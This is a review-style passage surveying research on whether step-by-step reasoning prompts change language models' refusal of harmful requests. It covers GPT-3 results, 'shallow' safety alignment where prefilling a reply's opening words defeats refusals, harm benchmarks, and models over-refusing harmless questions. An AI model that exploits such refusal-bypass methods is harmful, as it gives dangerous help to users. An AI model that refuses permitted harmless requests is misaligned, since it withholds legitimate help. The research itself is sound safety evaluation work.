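# Does asking a language model to reason step by step change its willingness to give harmful content?

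## What is compared when a model is asked to reason first

A large language model generates text one small piece at a time, each piece depending on all the text before it. The models behind chat services such as ChatGPT and Claude answer most requests but refuse some, such as requests for help with fraud or violence. Many can also write out their reasoning before they answer. Since 2022, researchers have tested whether this reasoning changes how often a model refuses. They give a model the same sensitive request twice, asking once for a direct answer and once for reasoning first, and count how often it complies in each case.

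Reasoning first makes unsafe answers more common in some experiments and less common in others. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, found that reasoning raised the share of unsafe answers at all four sizes they tested of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, saw the same tendency in three models and the opposite in a fourth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), an instruction to think step by step produced only small changes, some up and some down. Some of this disagreement probably reflects real differences between models, and some arises because "with reasoning" and "without reasoning" refer to several different pairs of conditions.

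### How a chat model comes to refuse

After its initial training on a large body of text, a model does not consistently refuse harmful requests. Developers teach it to refuse in later safety training, by rewarding the responses they want and penalising the ones they don't. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes the older form of this training, in which the model learns either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on how harmful the request looks. The training for GPT-5 instead penalises harmful output and otherwise rewards helpfulness, so the model can give a partial, cautious answer.

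Later training makes a large difference to how often a model gives unsafe answers. Latif and colleagues tested successive versions of OLMo 3, a model family whose developers publish versions from intermediate stages of training. On SORRY-Bench, a standard collection of harmful requests, the base version gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time and the finished chat version 3.9%.

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) point out that a chat model without reasoning must choose whether to refuse before its first word, because that word is already part of the reply ("Sorry" or "Sure"). They cite earlier work in which safety training mostly affected the first few words of output. A model that reasons first may write several paragraphs before its reply begins, and whether it will refuse can change at any point in them.

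### What a chain of thought is

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave the name "chain of thought" to a series of intermediate reasoning steps that leads to an answer. In one of their examples, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when it gave only an answer. After the researchers showed it a similar problem with the solution written out, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

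The steps help because later words depend on earlier ones. Once the 3 is written down, only an easy sum remains. Wei and colleagues checked this by replacing the steps with a row of dots and, separately, by moving the steps after the answer. Both variants did about as well as no reasoning. The steps therefore helped because of their content, and only when they came before the answer. Because later words depend on earlier ones, a chain of thought might also change whether a model refuses.

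Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that worked examples were unnecessary. They added only the words "Let's think step by step". An instruction like this is a step-by-step prompt. It raised the accuracy of one GPT-3 model from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, but did not improve accuracy on commonsense questions.

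Developers have since trained models to write a chain of thought without being prompted to. These reasoning models keep that text, called the reasoning trace, separate from the final answer. Some models also have a thinking switch, a setting that turns the trace on or off. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), thinking is on by default in Qwen3. When it is off, the place reserved for the trace remains but is empty.

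### Two opposed expectations

Many people expected reasoning to make models safer. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), which introduced the safety training for the company's o-series reasoning models, argues that models fail partly because they must respond at once, without working through borderline cases. In a chain of thought, a model can identify a disguised request, then recall and apply the relevant rule. In OpenAI's sample trace, its o1 model recognises that a disguised message asks for help avoiding the police, goes through the relevant policy and refuses. Reasoning should help with harmless requests too, since it can show that an alarming phrase has an innocent meaning.

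But OpenAI had trained o1 on the text of its safety policies and on examples of reasoning that cited them, so o1 had rules to recall. The argument is much weaker for a model that learned to reason mainly from mathematics and code.

The opposite expectation is that reasoning leads a model to answer a request it would otherwise have refused at once. Shaikh, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proposed this hypothesis in *On Second Thought, Let's Not Think Step by Step!* after GPT-3 models gave more harmful answers with a step-by-step prompt, though they said the exact mechanism was hard to identify. It could happen if safety training works mainly on the opening words of a reply, because a chain of thought puts a lot of other text before those words, and some of that text may already be a plan for doing what the user asked. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, saw something like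 this in Qwen3's responses. Long reasoning often led the model to focus on how to do the task, such as how to produce a detailed tutorial, instead of whether the task was harmful.

The main question is what the chain of thought is about. Reasoning about whether to help should make a model more likely to refuse a harmful request, and reasoning about how to help should make it less likely to refuse. The prompt "Let's think step by step" doesn't specify which kind of reasoning to write. The text may also matter little. Ri and colleagues argue for this view on the grounds that a model's internal state already predicts the outcome fairly well before any reasoning appears.

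### Four different comparisons

The oldest experiments compare a model's response to a request with its response to the same request plus a step-by-step prompt. The model's weights (the numbers set in training) stay the same. The position of the added words may matter. Shaikh and colleagues, following Kojima and colleagues, put the phrase at the start of the answer, so the model continued a reply that had already begun. *Refuse without Refusal* puts it before the request. When the phrase opens the answer, the model doesn't write its own first words, where a chat model would normally refuse. A rise in harmful answers could then come partly from the prompt's position and only partly from the reasoning.

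Switching a model's thinking on and off gives a cleaner test because the weights and the request stay the same, apart from a short flag in some cases. Latif and colleagues also kept the length limit and numerical precision constant within each size of Qwen3. But the switch still compares two trained modes of behaviour, because Qwen3's developers trained it on one set of examples with thinking and another without. If the two sets treated harmful requests differently, the resulting difference in the model's responses would look like an effect of thinking.

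Other researchers control a reasoning model's trace. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) did this with the DeepSeek-R1 models, forcing the trace to be empty, to open with a brief remark that the request needed little thought, or to continue well past the point where the model would have stopped. Varying the trace's length can show whether the effect grows with more reasoning. Comparing reasoning on with reasoning off cannot show this. The drawback is that an imposed trace may look unlike anything in the model's training, so some of the change in behaviour may be a reaction to the unfamiliar format.

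Finally, many papers compare a reasoning model with a different model that does not reason. OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o and found o1 better both at refusing malicious requests and at answering harmless ones. Jiang and colleagues compared DeepSeek's R1-70B with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the chat model from which DeepSeek had made it, and found that safety had got worse. It is tempting to read these as evidence for the two opposed expectations. They are weak evidence for either, because the models in each pair differ in much more than whether they reason:

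- OpenAI taught o1 the text of its safety rules, and by its own account no earlier method had done this. The rules, the reasoning or the combination could explain the improvement.
- DeepSeek gave its full-size R1 a stage of safety training with 106,000 labelled prompts. Yamaguchi and colleagues note that no such stage is documented for the smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output, and R1-70B is one of these.
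- Training a model to reason can itself loosen its refusals. Yan and colleagues trained eight models further on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with written solutions, and the rate of harmful responses rose by about 5 percentage points on average, though not in every model. Training on similar text that required only copying left the rate almost unchanged.

OLMo 3 comes closest to a fair comparison because its chat and reasoning branches start from the same base model. The final reasoning version gave unsafe answers to 7.6% of the SORRY-Bench requests, against 3.9% for the chat version. Latif and colleagues do not attribute the gap to reasoning, because the two branches also differ in training data and objectives. Such figures are useful for choosing which of two models to deploy, but measuring the effect of reasoning requires comparing the same model with and without it.

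### When the model reasons anyway

Using the same model in both conditions does not guarantee that the "without" condition is free of reasoning. For *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, a Wharton School report on accuracy rather than safety, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 198 doctoral-level science questions, 25 times in each of three conditions. One prompt told the model to answer directly without any explanation or thinking, and another told it to think step by step. The default condition added no instruction, and the models still wrote a short chain of thought most of the time.

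The choice of baseline therefore matters greatly. Compared with the direct-answer prompt, step-by-step prompting raised average scores by 13.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, neither of which is a reasoning model. By default, though, these models often reason step by step without being asked. The prompt was nearly redundant for reasoning models: o3-mini gained 2.9%, o4-mini gained 3.1%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 3.3%.

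A safety experiment can run into the same problem. If researchers add a step-by-step prompt to a recent model and see no change in refusals, reasoning may have no effect, or the model may have reasoned in both conditions. Forbidding reasoning gives a sharper contrast, but the instruction not to reason may have effects of its own. It is also uncertain how far the Wharton result applies to harmful requests, because a model that explains itself unasked on a physics question may still refuse a plainly harmful request in its first word.

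### Why one rate is not enough

The usual measure in these experiments is the harmful compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils, which many papers call the attack success rate. A judge (a person, a list of keywords or another model) labels each response, so the judge's mistakes affect the measured rate. Some responses are also hard to classify. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and counted 17% of the responses as full compliance and 4% as partial. A judge that can only answer yes or no has to count each partial case as either compliance or non-compliance.

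The larger difficulty, as OpenAI remarks, is that a model can be safe by refusing everything. Such a model would have a harmful compliance rate of zero but be useless. Researchers therefore also need the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. Suppose a model receives the same 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests twice, answering directly the first time and reasoning before it answers the second time. The figures below are invented.

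| Behaviour | Harmful requests fulfilled | Harmless requests refused | Errors out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| With reasoning, if it becomes more cautious | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| With reasoning, if it becomes more willing | 28 | 2 | 30 |
| With reasoning, if it judges requests better | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Refusing everything | 0 | 100 | 100 |

An experiment with harmful requests alone would find the same 8-point improvement in the second row and the fourth. Only the harmless requests reveal that in the second row the model has become no better at telling the two apart; it just refuses more. (The last column counts both kinds of error equally, which few people would do if the harmful requests concerned weapons.)

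Real models differ in this way too. On a deliberately hard set of harmful requests, Ri and colleagues measured a harmful compliance rate of 86.9% for Qwen3-8B and 26.5% for GPT-OSS-20B. But GPT-OSS-20B also had a much higher over-refusal rate, 44.9% compared with 6.0% for Qwen3-8B, so its lower compliance rate is not enough to call it far safer.

Reasoning can change which requests a model fulfils without changing either rate. For example, if it leads a model to refuse five harmful requests it used to fulfil and to fulfil five others it used to refuse, the harmful compliance rate stays the same. Ri and colleagues therefore also compared outcomes for individual requests, sampling 32 responses to each with thinking on and 32 with thinking off. The majority outcome was the same in both modes for 70% to 97% of requests, depending on the model and the set of requests.

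## The 2022 experiment on GPT-3

Research on this question began with Shaikh and colleagues, who released their paper in December 2022 and published a revised version at ACL, a leading language technology conference, in July 2023. Earlier in 2022, Kojima and colleagues had tested the prompt "Let's think step by step" on arithmetic, logic and commonsense questions. Shaikh and colleagues tested it on questions that a model should decline to answer and questions that could lead it to rely on a stereotype. They used three successive versions of OpenAI's largest GPT-3 model, text-davinci-001, 002 and 003.

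### The questions and the two prompts

The researchers used a model to write most of HarmfulQ, their test set of harmful questions. They gave 002 three example questions, about making a bomb, bullying someone and promoting racism, and asked for a list of similar ones. After every five new questions, they replaced the examples with three questions chosen at random from the model's output. They also varied the kind of question they asked for, choosing at random from racist, stereotypical, sexist, illegal, toxic and harmful. They used a text-similarity score to flag near-duplicates, reviewed those by hand, and stopped at 200 questions.

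All 15 sample questions in Shaikh and colleagues' appendix begin with "How do I" or "How can I". They state their aim openly but vary widely in seriousness. One is about getting away with murder, and another is about accessing restricted websites. The set contains no harmless questions, so the experiment could not measure over-refusal.

Each model answered every question under two conditions. The standard prompt contained only the question. The other prompt added "Let's think step by step" at the start of the answer, and the model continued from there. The researchers' published templates put this phrase after the label "A:", while an illustration in the paper puts it directly after the question, without the label. The multiple-choice stereotype tests also had a second stage, in which the words "So the answer is" prompted the model to make a final choice after its reasoning. HarmfulQ had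 no second stage, so whatever the model wrote after "Let's think step by step" was both its chain of thought and its answer.

The researchers generated five answers to each question under each condition, or 1,000 for each model and prompt. They set the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to 0.7 and limited each answer to 256 tokens (small pieces of text). They then labelled each answer by hand as either encouraging or discouraging harmful behaviour. For example, instructions for making a bomb count as encouraging, while a reply that bomb-making is a crime counts as discouraging. The percentage of discouraging answers approximates a refusal rate, and the remainder approximates the rate of harmful compliance.

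### The newest model lost the most

| Model | Discouraging answers, standard prompt | Discouraging answers, step-by-step prompt | Change in points | Share of discouraging answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | 19% | 18% | −1.1 | about 6% |
| text-davinci-002 | 19% | 15% | −3.9 | about 20% |
| text-davinci-003 | 78% | 25% | −53.1 | about 68% |

Shaikh and colleagues summarise these results as an average drop of 19.4 points, but nearly all of that comes from 003, whose harmful answers rose from 22% to 75%. The change for 001 is smaller than its margin of error. The margins, between 1 and 3 points, appear to cover only the variation between repeated answers to the same 200 questions, so a different set of questions could shift the results by more.

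The share of discouraging answers fell furthest in 003, the model with the best safety training. According to Shaikh and colleagues, 002 and 003 are the same underlying model and differ only in their later training. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports, citing OpenAI's documentation, that 002 learned from selected example answers, whereas 003 went through reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own answers and training makes the highly scored ones more likely. With the standard prompt, the new training raised the share of discouraging answers from 19% to 78%, a gain of 59 points. With the step-by-step prompt, the gain was only 10 points, from 15% to 25%, so the step-by-step phrase cancelled about five-sixths of the gain from the new training.

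A model that discourages harm in only 19% of its answers cannot drop by more than 19 points, however strongly the phrase affects it. The small drops for 001 and 002 are therefore weak evidence that the phrase is harmless. But 003 also lost a much larger share of its discouraging answers than the other two did, so low starting rates explain only part of the pattern. Something about the refusals that 003 had learned made them unusually easy to lose.

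### What the harmful answers looked like

To find out how the reasoning went wrong, Shaikh and colleagues read a random sample of answers that had switched from acceptable to harmful when they added the phrase. On HarmfulQ, every harmful chain of reasoning set out explicit steps. 13% of these chains included some hesitation, such as initial advice to consider the impact of the behaviour, but generally went on to give harmful content.

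The 13% is the share of harmful chains of thought that contained a hesitation. It doesn't show how often hesitation led to a refusal, because the sample included only harmful answers and so excluded every case in which the model hesitated and then declined.

The sample also came entirely from 002, which had lost only 3.9 points. The researchers did not read a sample from 003, which showed the large effect. It is also unclear how many harmful chains they read. They report reading 150 outputs, 50 per benchmark, which accounts for the three stereotype tests but leaves none for HarmfulQ.

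They also noticed that when a model gave a harmful answer under both prompts, the answer with the step-by-step prompt was more detailed, but they did not measure this. If they are right, the prompt made harmful answers worse as well as more common, and a count of harmful answers would not show that they were worse.

### The stereotype tests

The rest of the experiment used three existing tests of social bias: CrowS-Pairs, StereoSet and BBQ. Each question offered a stereotyped option, its opposite and some version of "unknown". The questions never gave enough information to decide, so "unknown" was always correct.

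In one CrowS-Pairs item, the first option says that Mike was an American soldier recovering in hospital, and the second says the same of Chen Lang. The model has to pick the more accurate sentence. With the standard prompt, it correctly chose "Not known". With the step-by-step prompt, it chose Mike, writing that he was American but that it could find no information about Chen Lang's nationality, although the options describe both men identically. Shaikh and colleagues found invented, stereotyped details of this kind in 37% of the faulty chains they read. *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025) also identifies repeated stereotypes and irrelevant added information as failure patterns in the traces of newer reasoning models.

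On average, the phrase lowered the share of "unknown" answers by 8.8 points, but the effect varied widely between models. The share fell by about 11 points for 001 and 17.5 for 002, and rose by about 2 for 003. The phrase therefore made 003 far more willing to answer harmful questions but, if anything, slightly less inclined to stereotype. Small changes in prompt format also had large effects. On CrowS-Pairs, the phrase raised 001's share by 3.6 points in one format and lowered it by 28.7 in another. HarmfulQ was tested in only one format, so it is unknown how much the 53-point drop depended on the format.

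Larger models tended to lose more points. Across three sizes of the 001 series, the loss grew from 6 to 14 to 29 points on CrowS-Pairs and from 4 to 10 to 31 on StereoSet. On BBQ, the two smaller models gained points and only the largest lost them. The trend was rougher in Google's Flan models, which were explicitly trained to reason step by step. The smallest gained 13 points on average, and the larger ones generally lost about 5.

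These results are the basis for the abstract's claim that harmful chains of thought become more common with model size and less common with better instruction-following. The claim doesn't extend to HarmfulQ, where the researchers did not compare model sizes and the model with the most advanced training had the largest drop.

Finally, they added an instruction to treat people equally and to choose "unknown" when the information was insufficient. With this instruction, the step-by-step phrase still lowered 002's scores by an average of 11.8 points, but it lowered 003's by only about 1. Shaikh and colleagues conclude that such instructions may work for models that are good at following them. The result for 003 is weaker evidence than it looks, because in the same prompt format without the instruction, the phrase had raised 003's scores by about 6.5 points on average, so there was no loss for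 the instruction to reverse. The instruction did help 002, raising its scores with the phrase present from between 39% and 53% to between 83% and 90%. The researchers did not try a comparable instruction on HarmfulQ.

### Was it the reasoning?

In the first version of their paper, Shaikh and colleagues advised against step-by-step prompts on harmful topics unless alignment improved or the prompt included explicit mitigation instructions. In the revised version, they recommended caution. In both, they treated "Let's think step by step" as a way of making the model reason. That is a fair description in arithmetic, where the steps are intermediate results used to reach a number. But the answer to a "how do I" question is usually a list of steps, so when a model continues the phrase with a numbered list of things to do, it is already giving the help rather than reasoning its way to a decision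 to help.

The phrase's position at the start of the answer raises a second doubt. Shaikh and colleagues could put it there because the GPT-3 models were completion models, which continue whatever text they receive. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability*, the interface for these models took one free-form text, while the later chat interface can keep the user's words separate from other instructions. Later tests of the prompt mostly add the phrase to the user's request instead.

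The phrase may have lowered 003's refusal rate only because it took the place where a refusal would normally go. If so, any other cooperative opening might have done the same, without any reasoning. Shaikh and colleagues did not test this explanation, which became much more plausible two years later.

### Refusals that depend on their first few words

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's answer. They call this shallow safety alignment. They tested chat models from the Llama-2 and Gemma families, mostly on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, and used GPT-4 to judge the responses.

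Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the Gemma chat model began 96.7% of its answers with "I am unable". The base versions of both models had no safety training, but starting their answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. A model can continue a refusal sensibly without safety training because it has learned from ordinary text how refusals go on. Safety training could therefore achieve most of its effect by teaching the model to begin its answer with a few words of refusal.

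To check whether training works this way, Qi and colleagues compared each chat model with its base version on a set of harmful answers. They used KL divergence to measure how far apart the two models' predictions were for each token. The predictions differed most over the first few tokens. Further into a harmful answer, the chat model predicted much the same words as the base model, which had no safety training.

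A simple product shows why this is a weakness. The probability that a model writes a particular harmful answer *h* to a request *x* is

P(*h* | *x*) = P(first token | *x*) × P(the rest | *x*, first token).

Training can reduce the product to zero by reducing only the first factor, even if the second stays at 1. The model then looks perfectly safe as long as it chooses its own first token. If that token comes from somewhere else, only the second factor matters, and training has not changed it. Qi and colleagues give this as an extreme case, but their measurements show a similar pattern. Chat models that had almost never complied did so more than half the time when a harmful answer was already under way.

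They suggest two reasons for this. The first is that people who write example answers don't write ones that start to help and then refuse, so the model gets no examples of recovering from a cooperative opening. The second is that reinforcement learning scores only answers the model generates itself. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a cooperative opening, so training almost never penalizes what would follow one. The second reason fits 003 well, since reinforcement learning set it apart from 002.

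Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a reason that applies to both kinds of training. A language model tends to continue a text in the way it has begun. After a few words of refusal, even the base model gives high probability to the words that come next, so training has little left to correct. They prove that if the base model gives the correct next token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its predictions is smaller than *C*√(2ε), where *C* is a constant. This gradient measures how strongly the predictions respond to a small adjustment of the weights. The effect of training at that position therefore approaches zero as ε does.

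In the two Llama models that Lyu and colleagues measured, the probability rose sharply after the first few tokens, for both refusals and harmful answers, but levelled off at around 0.5. At that value the bound is *C*, which rules out nothing. The measurements support the general idea that models continue what they have begun, as the researchers acknowledge, but do not meet the proof's strict condition.

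### How well this explains the GPT-3 result

The opening-words explanation accounts for three of the 2022 results. The model that refused most often to begin with had the largest drop in refusals. The harmful chains were plain lists of steps, with little sign that the model had weighed whether to answer. And 003 did not get worse on the stereotype tests, where it could choose the right answer from a list without first refusing. Shaikh and colleagues suspected that safety training had covered up harmful tendencies without removing them, and that the phrase exposed them. Shallow alignment would be a specific form of what they suspected.

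Other evidence fits less well. The phrase also led 001 and 002 to choose far more stereotyped answers, and displaced refusals cannot explain that. In those cases the content of the reasoning seems to have done the damage, as in the example of the two soldiers. Shaikh and colleagues also report an informal observation that phrases such as "think fast" gave less harmful output than "think step by step". If any words in that position were enough to displace a refusal, the choice of phrase should have mattered less. (It could still matter because "step by step" invites a list, which is a different thing from inviting reasoning.)

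The two sets of experiments also differ in how the answer begins. Qi and colleagues started their models partway into a harmful answer. "Let's think step by step" contains nothing harmful, and a model could easily follow it with reasons to decline, as 003 still did in about a quarter of its answers. Qi's experiments therefore don't establish whether a neutral opening is enough to stop a model from refusing.

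Shaikh and colleagues did not test whether other text in place of the phrase would also reduce refusals on HarmfulQ. Kojima and colleagues had run this control for arithmetic. Irrelevant remarks, such as one about the weather, left 002's accuracy at or below its normal 17.7%, while the single word "First," raised it to 77.3%, almost as high as the full phrase did. In arithmetic, then, the phrase worked by starting the model on a series of steps, not merely by filling the position. If a remark about the weather had also cut 003's refusals from 78% to around 25%, the position would have been responsible. If refusals had stayed near 78%, the invitation to give steps would have been responsible, though the control would not show whether reasoning or simply listing instructions made the difference.

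Nobody can run that control through OpenAI's public service anymore, because OpenAI retired all three models in January 2024. The models are several generations behind current systems, and their results can't be used to predict how a current model would respond to the same phrase. Even in 2023, Bhardwaj and Poria found that GPT-4 and ChatGPT refused nearly all of the HarmfulQ questions with or without the phrase, as reported in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models using Chain of Utterances for Safety-Alignment*.

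The explanation from opening words may not apply equally to newer models either. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, describes the evidence for shallow alignment as compatible with selected models and settings, and warns against generalising findings about where refusal is located inside a model. Training can also make refusals depend less on how an answer starts. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 artificial examples in which an answer begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. When they then started the model partway into a harmful answer, it continued harmfully less than 5% of the time, compared with 42% to 57% before, and its general usefulness hardly changed. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged training method suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer 2.7 times as strongly as standard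 training did.

Among models that reason before they answer, the most relevant case is *ShallowDefend* (2026), which trains a model to assess a request before deciding how to respond. The effect of its safety training was not concentrated in the first few tokens but spread over the assessment, peaking near the decision. In such a model, safety training takes effect in the text before the answer. If the opening-words explanation is right, 003 had learned to refuse only at the start of its response, and the reasoning took up that position.

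## Later tests of the "step by step" prompt

"Let's think step by step" may have weakened GPT-3's refusals only by taking their place at the start of the answer. If so, it should do little harm inside the user's request, where most later researchers have put it. Most of their results fit that prediction, but one study found sizeable increases in harmful answers from some models.

### Technology questions answered in text or code

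*How (un)ethical are instruction-centric responses of LLMs?* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models give more harmful content when they answer in the form of a program. Its dataset, TechHazardQA, has 7,745 harmful questions on seven technological topics, with more than a thousand on each. A Mistral model with little safety training wrote the questions, and the researchers removed the harmless ones by hand. A model could answer each question in ordinary text or in pseudocode, an outline of a program that mixes code with plain words.

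The researchers tested four openly available models from 2023: two sizes of Meta's Llama-2 chat model, which had extensive safety training, and two models from the company Mistral. Each model answered in both formats under three conditions: a direct request, a request with a step-by-step prompt, and a few-shot prompt, which first shows the model an example question and answer. GPT-4 judged whether each response raised ethical concerns. Three students checked 30% of the responses and agreed with GPT-4 on 97.5% of them. This criterion is broader than harmful compliance, because a response can raise an ethical concern without giving the user any real help.

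The table shows the percentage of text answers judged harmful, first with the direct prompt and then with the step-by-step prompt.

| Topic | Llama-2-7b | Llama-2-13b | Mistral-7B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biotechnology and genetic engineering | 32.2 → 21.6 | 10.5 → 22.3 | 71.9 → 80.6 | 84.9 → 91.3 |
| Nuclear technology and terrorism | 15.7 → 14.7 | 2.7 → 11.3 | 59.6 → 75.3 | 85.2 → 87.8 |
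| Chemical and biological weapons | 14.9 → 8.5 | 7.7 → 10.6 | 78.7 → 80.1 | 85.8 → 94.3 |
| Cybersecurity | 40.5 → 10.1 | 14.2 → 16.9 | 61.5 → 77.1 | 89.0 → 89.7 |
| Finance and banking | 22.0 → 15.5 | 10.0 → 15.8 | 58.7 → 74.4 | 85.8 → 90.6 |
| Social media | 13.3 → 12.9 | 8.2 → 15.0 | 50.0 → 76.9 | 87.6 → 91.5 |
| Public health and pharmacology | 30.0 → 19.2 | 14.8 → 20.3 | 81.7 → 79.1 | 90.6 → 92.4 |
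| Average of the seven | 24.1 → 14.6 | 9.7 → 16.0 | 66.0 → 77.6 | 87.0 → 91.1 |

The direction of the change depended much more on the model than on the topic. Llama-2-7b gave fewer harmful answers on all seven topics, while Llama-2-13b and Mixtral gave more on all seven and Mistral-7B gave more on six. The two Llama models come from the same developer and series, so even closely related models can respond to the phrase in opposite ways. Mixtral had little room to get worse because it answered most of the questions harmfully under every condition. The researchers' link for Mixtral leads to the base version, which has no safety training.

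The phrase may have produced little reasoning here, because the text prompt in both the direct and step-by-step conditions also included an instruction to give only the answer and print nothing else.

The increases look larger in the pseudocode results. The step-by-step version raised the average harmful rate from 47% to 66% for Llama-2-13b, from 63% to 85% for Mistral-7B and from 70% to 90% for Mixtral. Llama-2-7b, which started at 83%, rose to 87%. But the added words in this format asked for the code step by step, without asking the model to think first. The steps are the harmful content, as with the "how do I" questions put to GPT-3, so the increase is poor evidence about the effect of reasoning.

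Banerjee and colleagues also used a separate model to score how harmful the responses were. With the step-by-step prompt, the text answers scored as more harmful for all four models on all seven topics. Even Llama-2-7b's average score rose, from 1.9 to 3.4, although its share of harmful answers fell from 24% to 15%. Shaikh and colleagues had noticed informally that GPT-3's harmful answers became more detailed with the phrase, and this result is consistent with that. It is only suggestive, though, because the scoring model may also give bad scores to muddled answers. The model came from OpenAssistant, a project to build an open chat assistant, and scoring models of this kind learn which answers people prefer.

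### The opposite result on other questions

The same four models also answered NicheHazardQA, a set of about 500 harmful questions on mostly less technical subjects. The step-by-step prompt lowered the rate of harmful text answers for every model on every topic. The average fall ranged from 4 points on cruelty and violence to 17 points on controlling learners' thoughts and emotions. Harmful pseudocode answers also became less common, except on conspiracy theories, where the rate didn't change. On AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful questions, the prompt lowered pseudocode rates by 8 to 10 points and hardly changed text rates.

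Banerjee and colleagues attribute the difference to the "extreme adversarial nature" of TechHazardQA. Banerjee (2025), in *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe*, a doctoral thesis that reports the same work, gives the same figures by topic and the same explanation. The figures don't support it well:

- If TechHazardQA were harder to refuse, models should give more harmful answers to it when asked directly. Llama-2-13b gave fewer. Its text rates were 3% to 15% on TechHazardQA's topics, compared with 18% to 33% on NicheHazardQA's, and its pseudocode rates were lower too.
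- The prompt did help one model on TechHazardQA, since Llama-2-7b's text rates fell on every topic.
- The subjects overlap. On NicheHazardQA's questions about weapons technology, Llama-2-13b's text rate fell from 33% to 22%. On TechHazardQA's chemical and nuclear topics it rose.

The questions are also not adversarial in the usual sense, since the published examples state their harmful aim openly. Another possible explanation is that the researchers chose the TechHazardQA questions because code could answer them. An instruction to produce code step by step may suit such questions better than questions about propaganda. That could explain the pseudocode results but not the text results, and nobody has tested it.

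The NicheHazardQA figures are oddly similar across the four models. When asked directly for text, the models gave harmful answers at rates within 9 points of one another on every topic, whereas on TechHazardQA their rates ranged from 10% to 87%. The prompt's effects were also nearly identical. For example, the rate of harmful pseudocode answers on hate speech fell by 24, 24, 25.5 and 24 points. A base model and a heavily safety-trained chat model would not normally behave so alike, and Banerjee and colleagues do not discuss the similarity. Until someone repeats the experiment, the NicheHazardQA result is weak evidence that the phrase makes models safer.

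The few-shot results show that a prompt's effect can depend on the answer format. On NicheHazardQA, examples reduced harmful pseudocode for all four models, but they raised the rate of harmful text answers about fake news and weapons technology from 28–39% to 89–99%. The paper's statement that examples reduced harm across all topics therefore holds only for pseudocode.

### Models trained to refuse in three different ways

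The step-by-step test in *Refuse without Refusal* is a small part of a study of over-refusal. Two researchers at POSTECH in South Korea wanted to know why safety-trained models refuse harmless questions such as "How do I blow up a balloon?" They suspected that the cause was the stock apology at the start of most training examples. In the public safety dataset they used, 89% of the example responses open with a refusal and then explain it.

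The researchers split each response into a stock refusal statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that," and a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request, for instance that blowing up a house is illegal and could kill people. They then trained base models from four families (Llama 3.1, Mistral, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5) on statements only, rationales only, or both. Each training set had 256 safety examples and 1,024 ordinary ones, so only the form of the safety responses varied.

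The form made a large difference. Llama answered 71% of the 250 harmless but alarmingly worded questions in XSTest-Safe after training on rationales alone, but only 39% after training on statement and rationale together. Its harmful compliance rate on AdvBench was 2% in both cases. Replacing the apology with a fixed "Thank you for asking!" raised the 39% only to 44%, so the opening words evidently matter even when they don't express a refusal. The researchers suggest that a model comes to associate any fixed opening in its safety examples with alarming words such as "kill", and then refuses when those words appear.

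In an appendix, they added "Let's think step by step." before every test question, without retraining the models. The table shows the percentage of XSTest-Safe questions the models answered, first without the phrase and then with it, where higher is better.

| Model | Trained on statements | Trained on rationales | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48 → 47 | 71 → 72 | 39 → 41 |
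| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 56 → 48 | 75 → 79 | 49 → 50 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 50 → 43 | 68 → 67 | 44 → 44 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31 → 30 | 65 → 65 | 37 → 36 |

On OKTest, a similar set of harmless questions, the changes ranged from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 5. On AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct, a second set of harmful questions, the twelve trained models complied with 0% to 6% of requests without the phrase and 0% to 4% with it. No model's compliance rate on either set rose by more than 2 points or fell by more than 3.

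The models' rates of compliance with harmful requests were too low to fall much further but could have risen a lot. Even so, the models showed nothing like text-davinci-003's loss of refusals. This is good evidence that the phrase doesn't reliably undo refusals when it is part of the request. It is weaker evidence about the effect of reasoning, because the appendix reports only how often the models complied. They had just learned how to respond from about 1,300 short examples and may have ignored the phrase.

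### Why the designs give different answers

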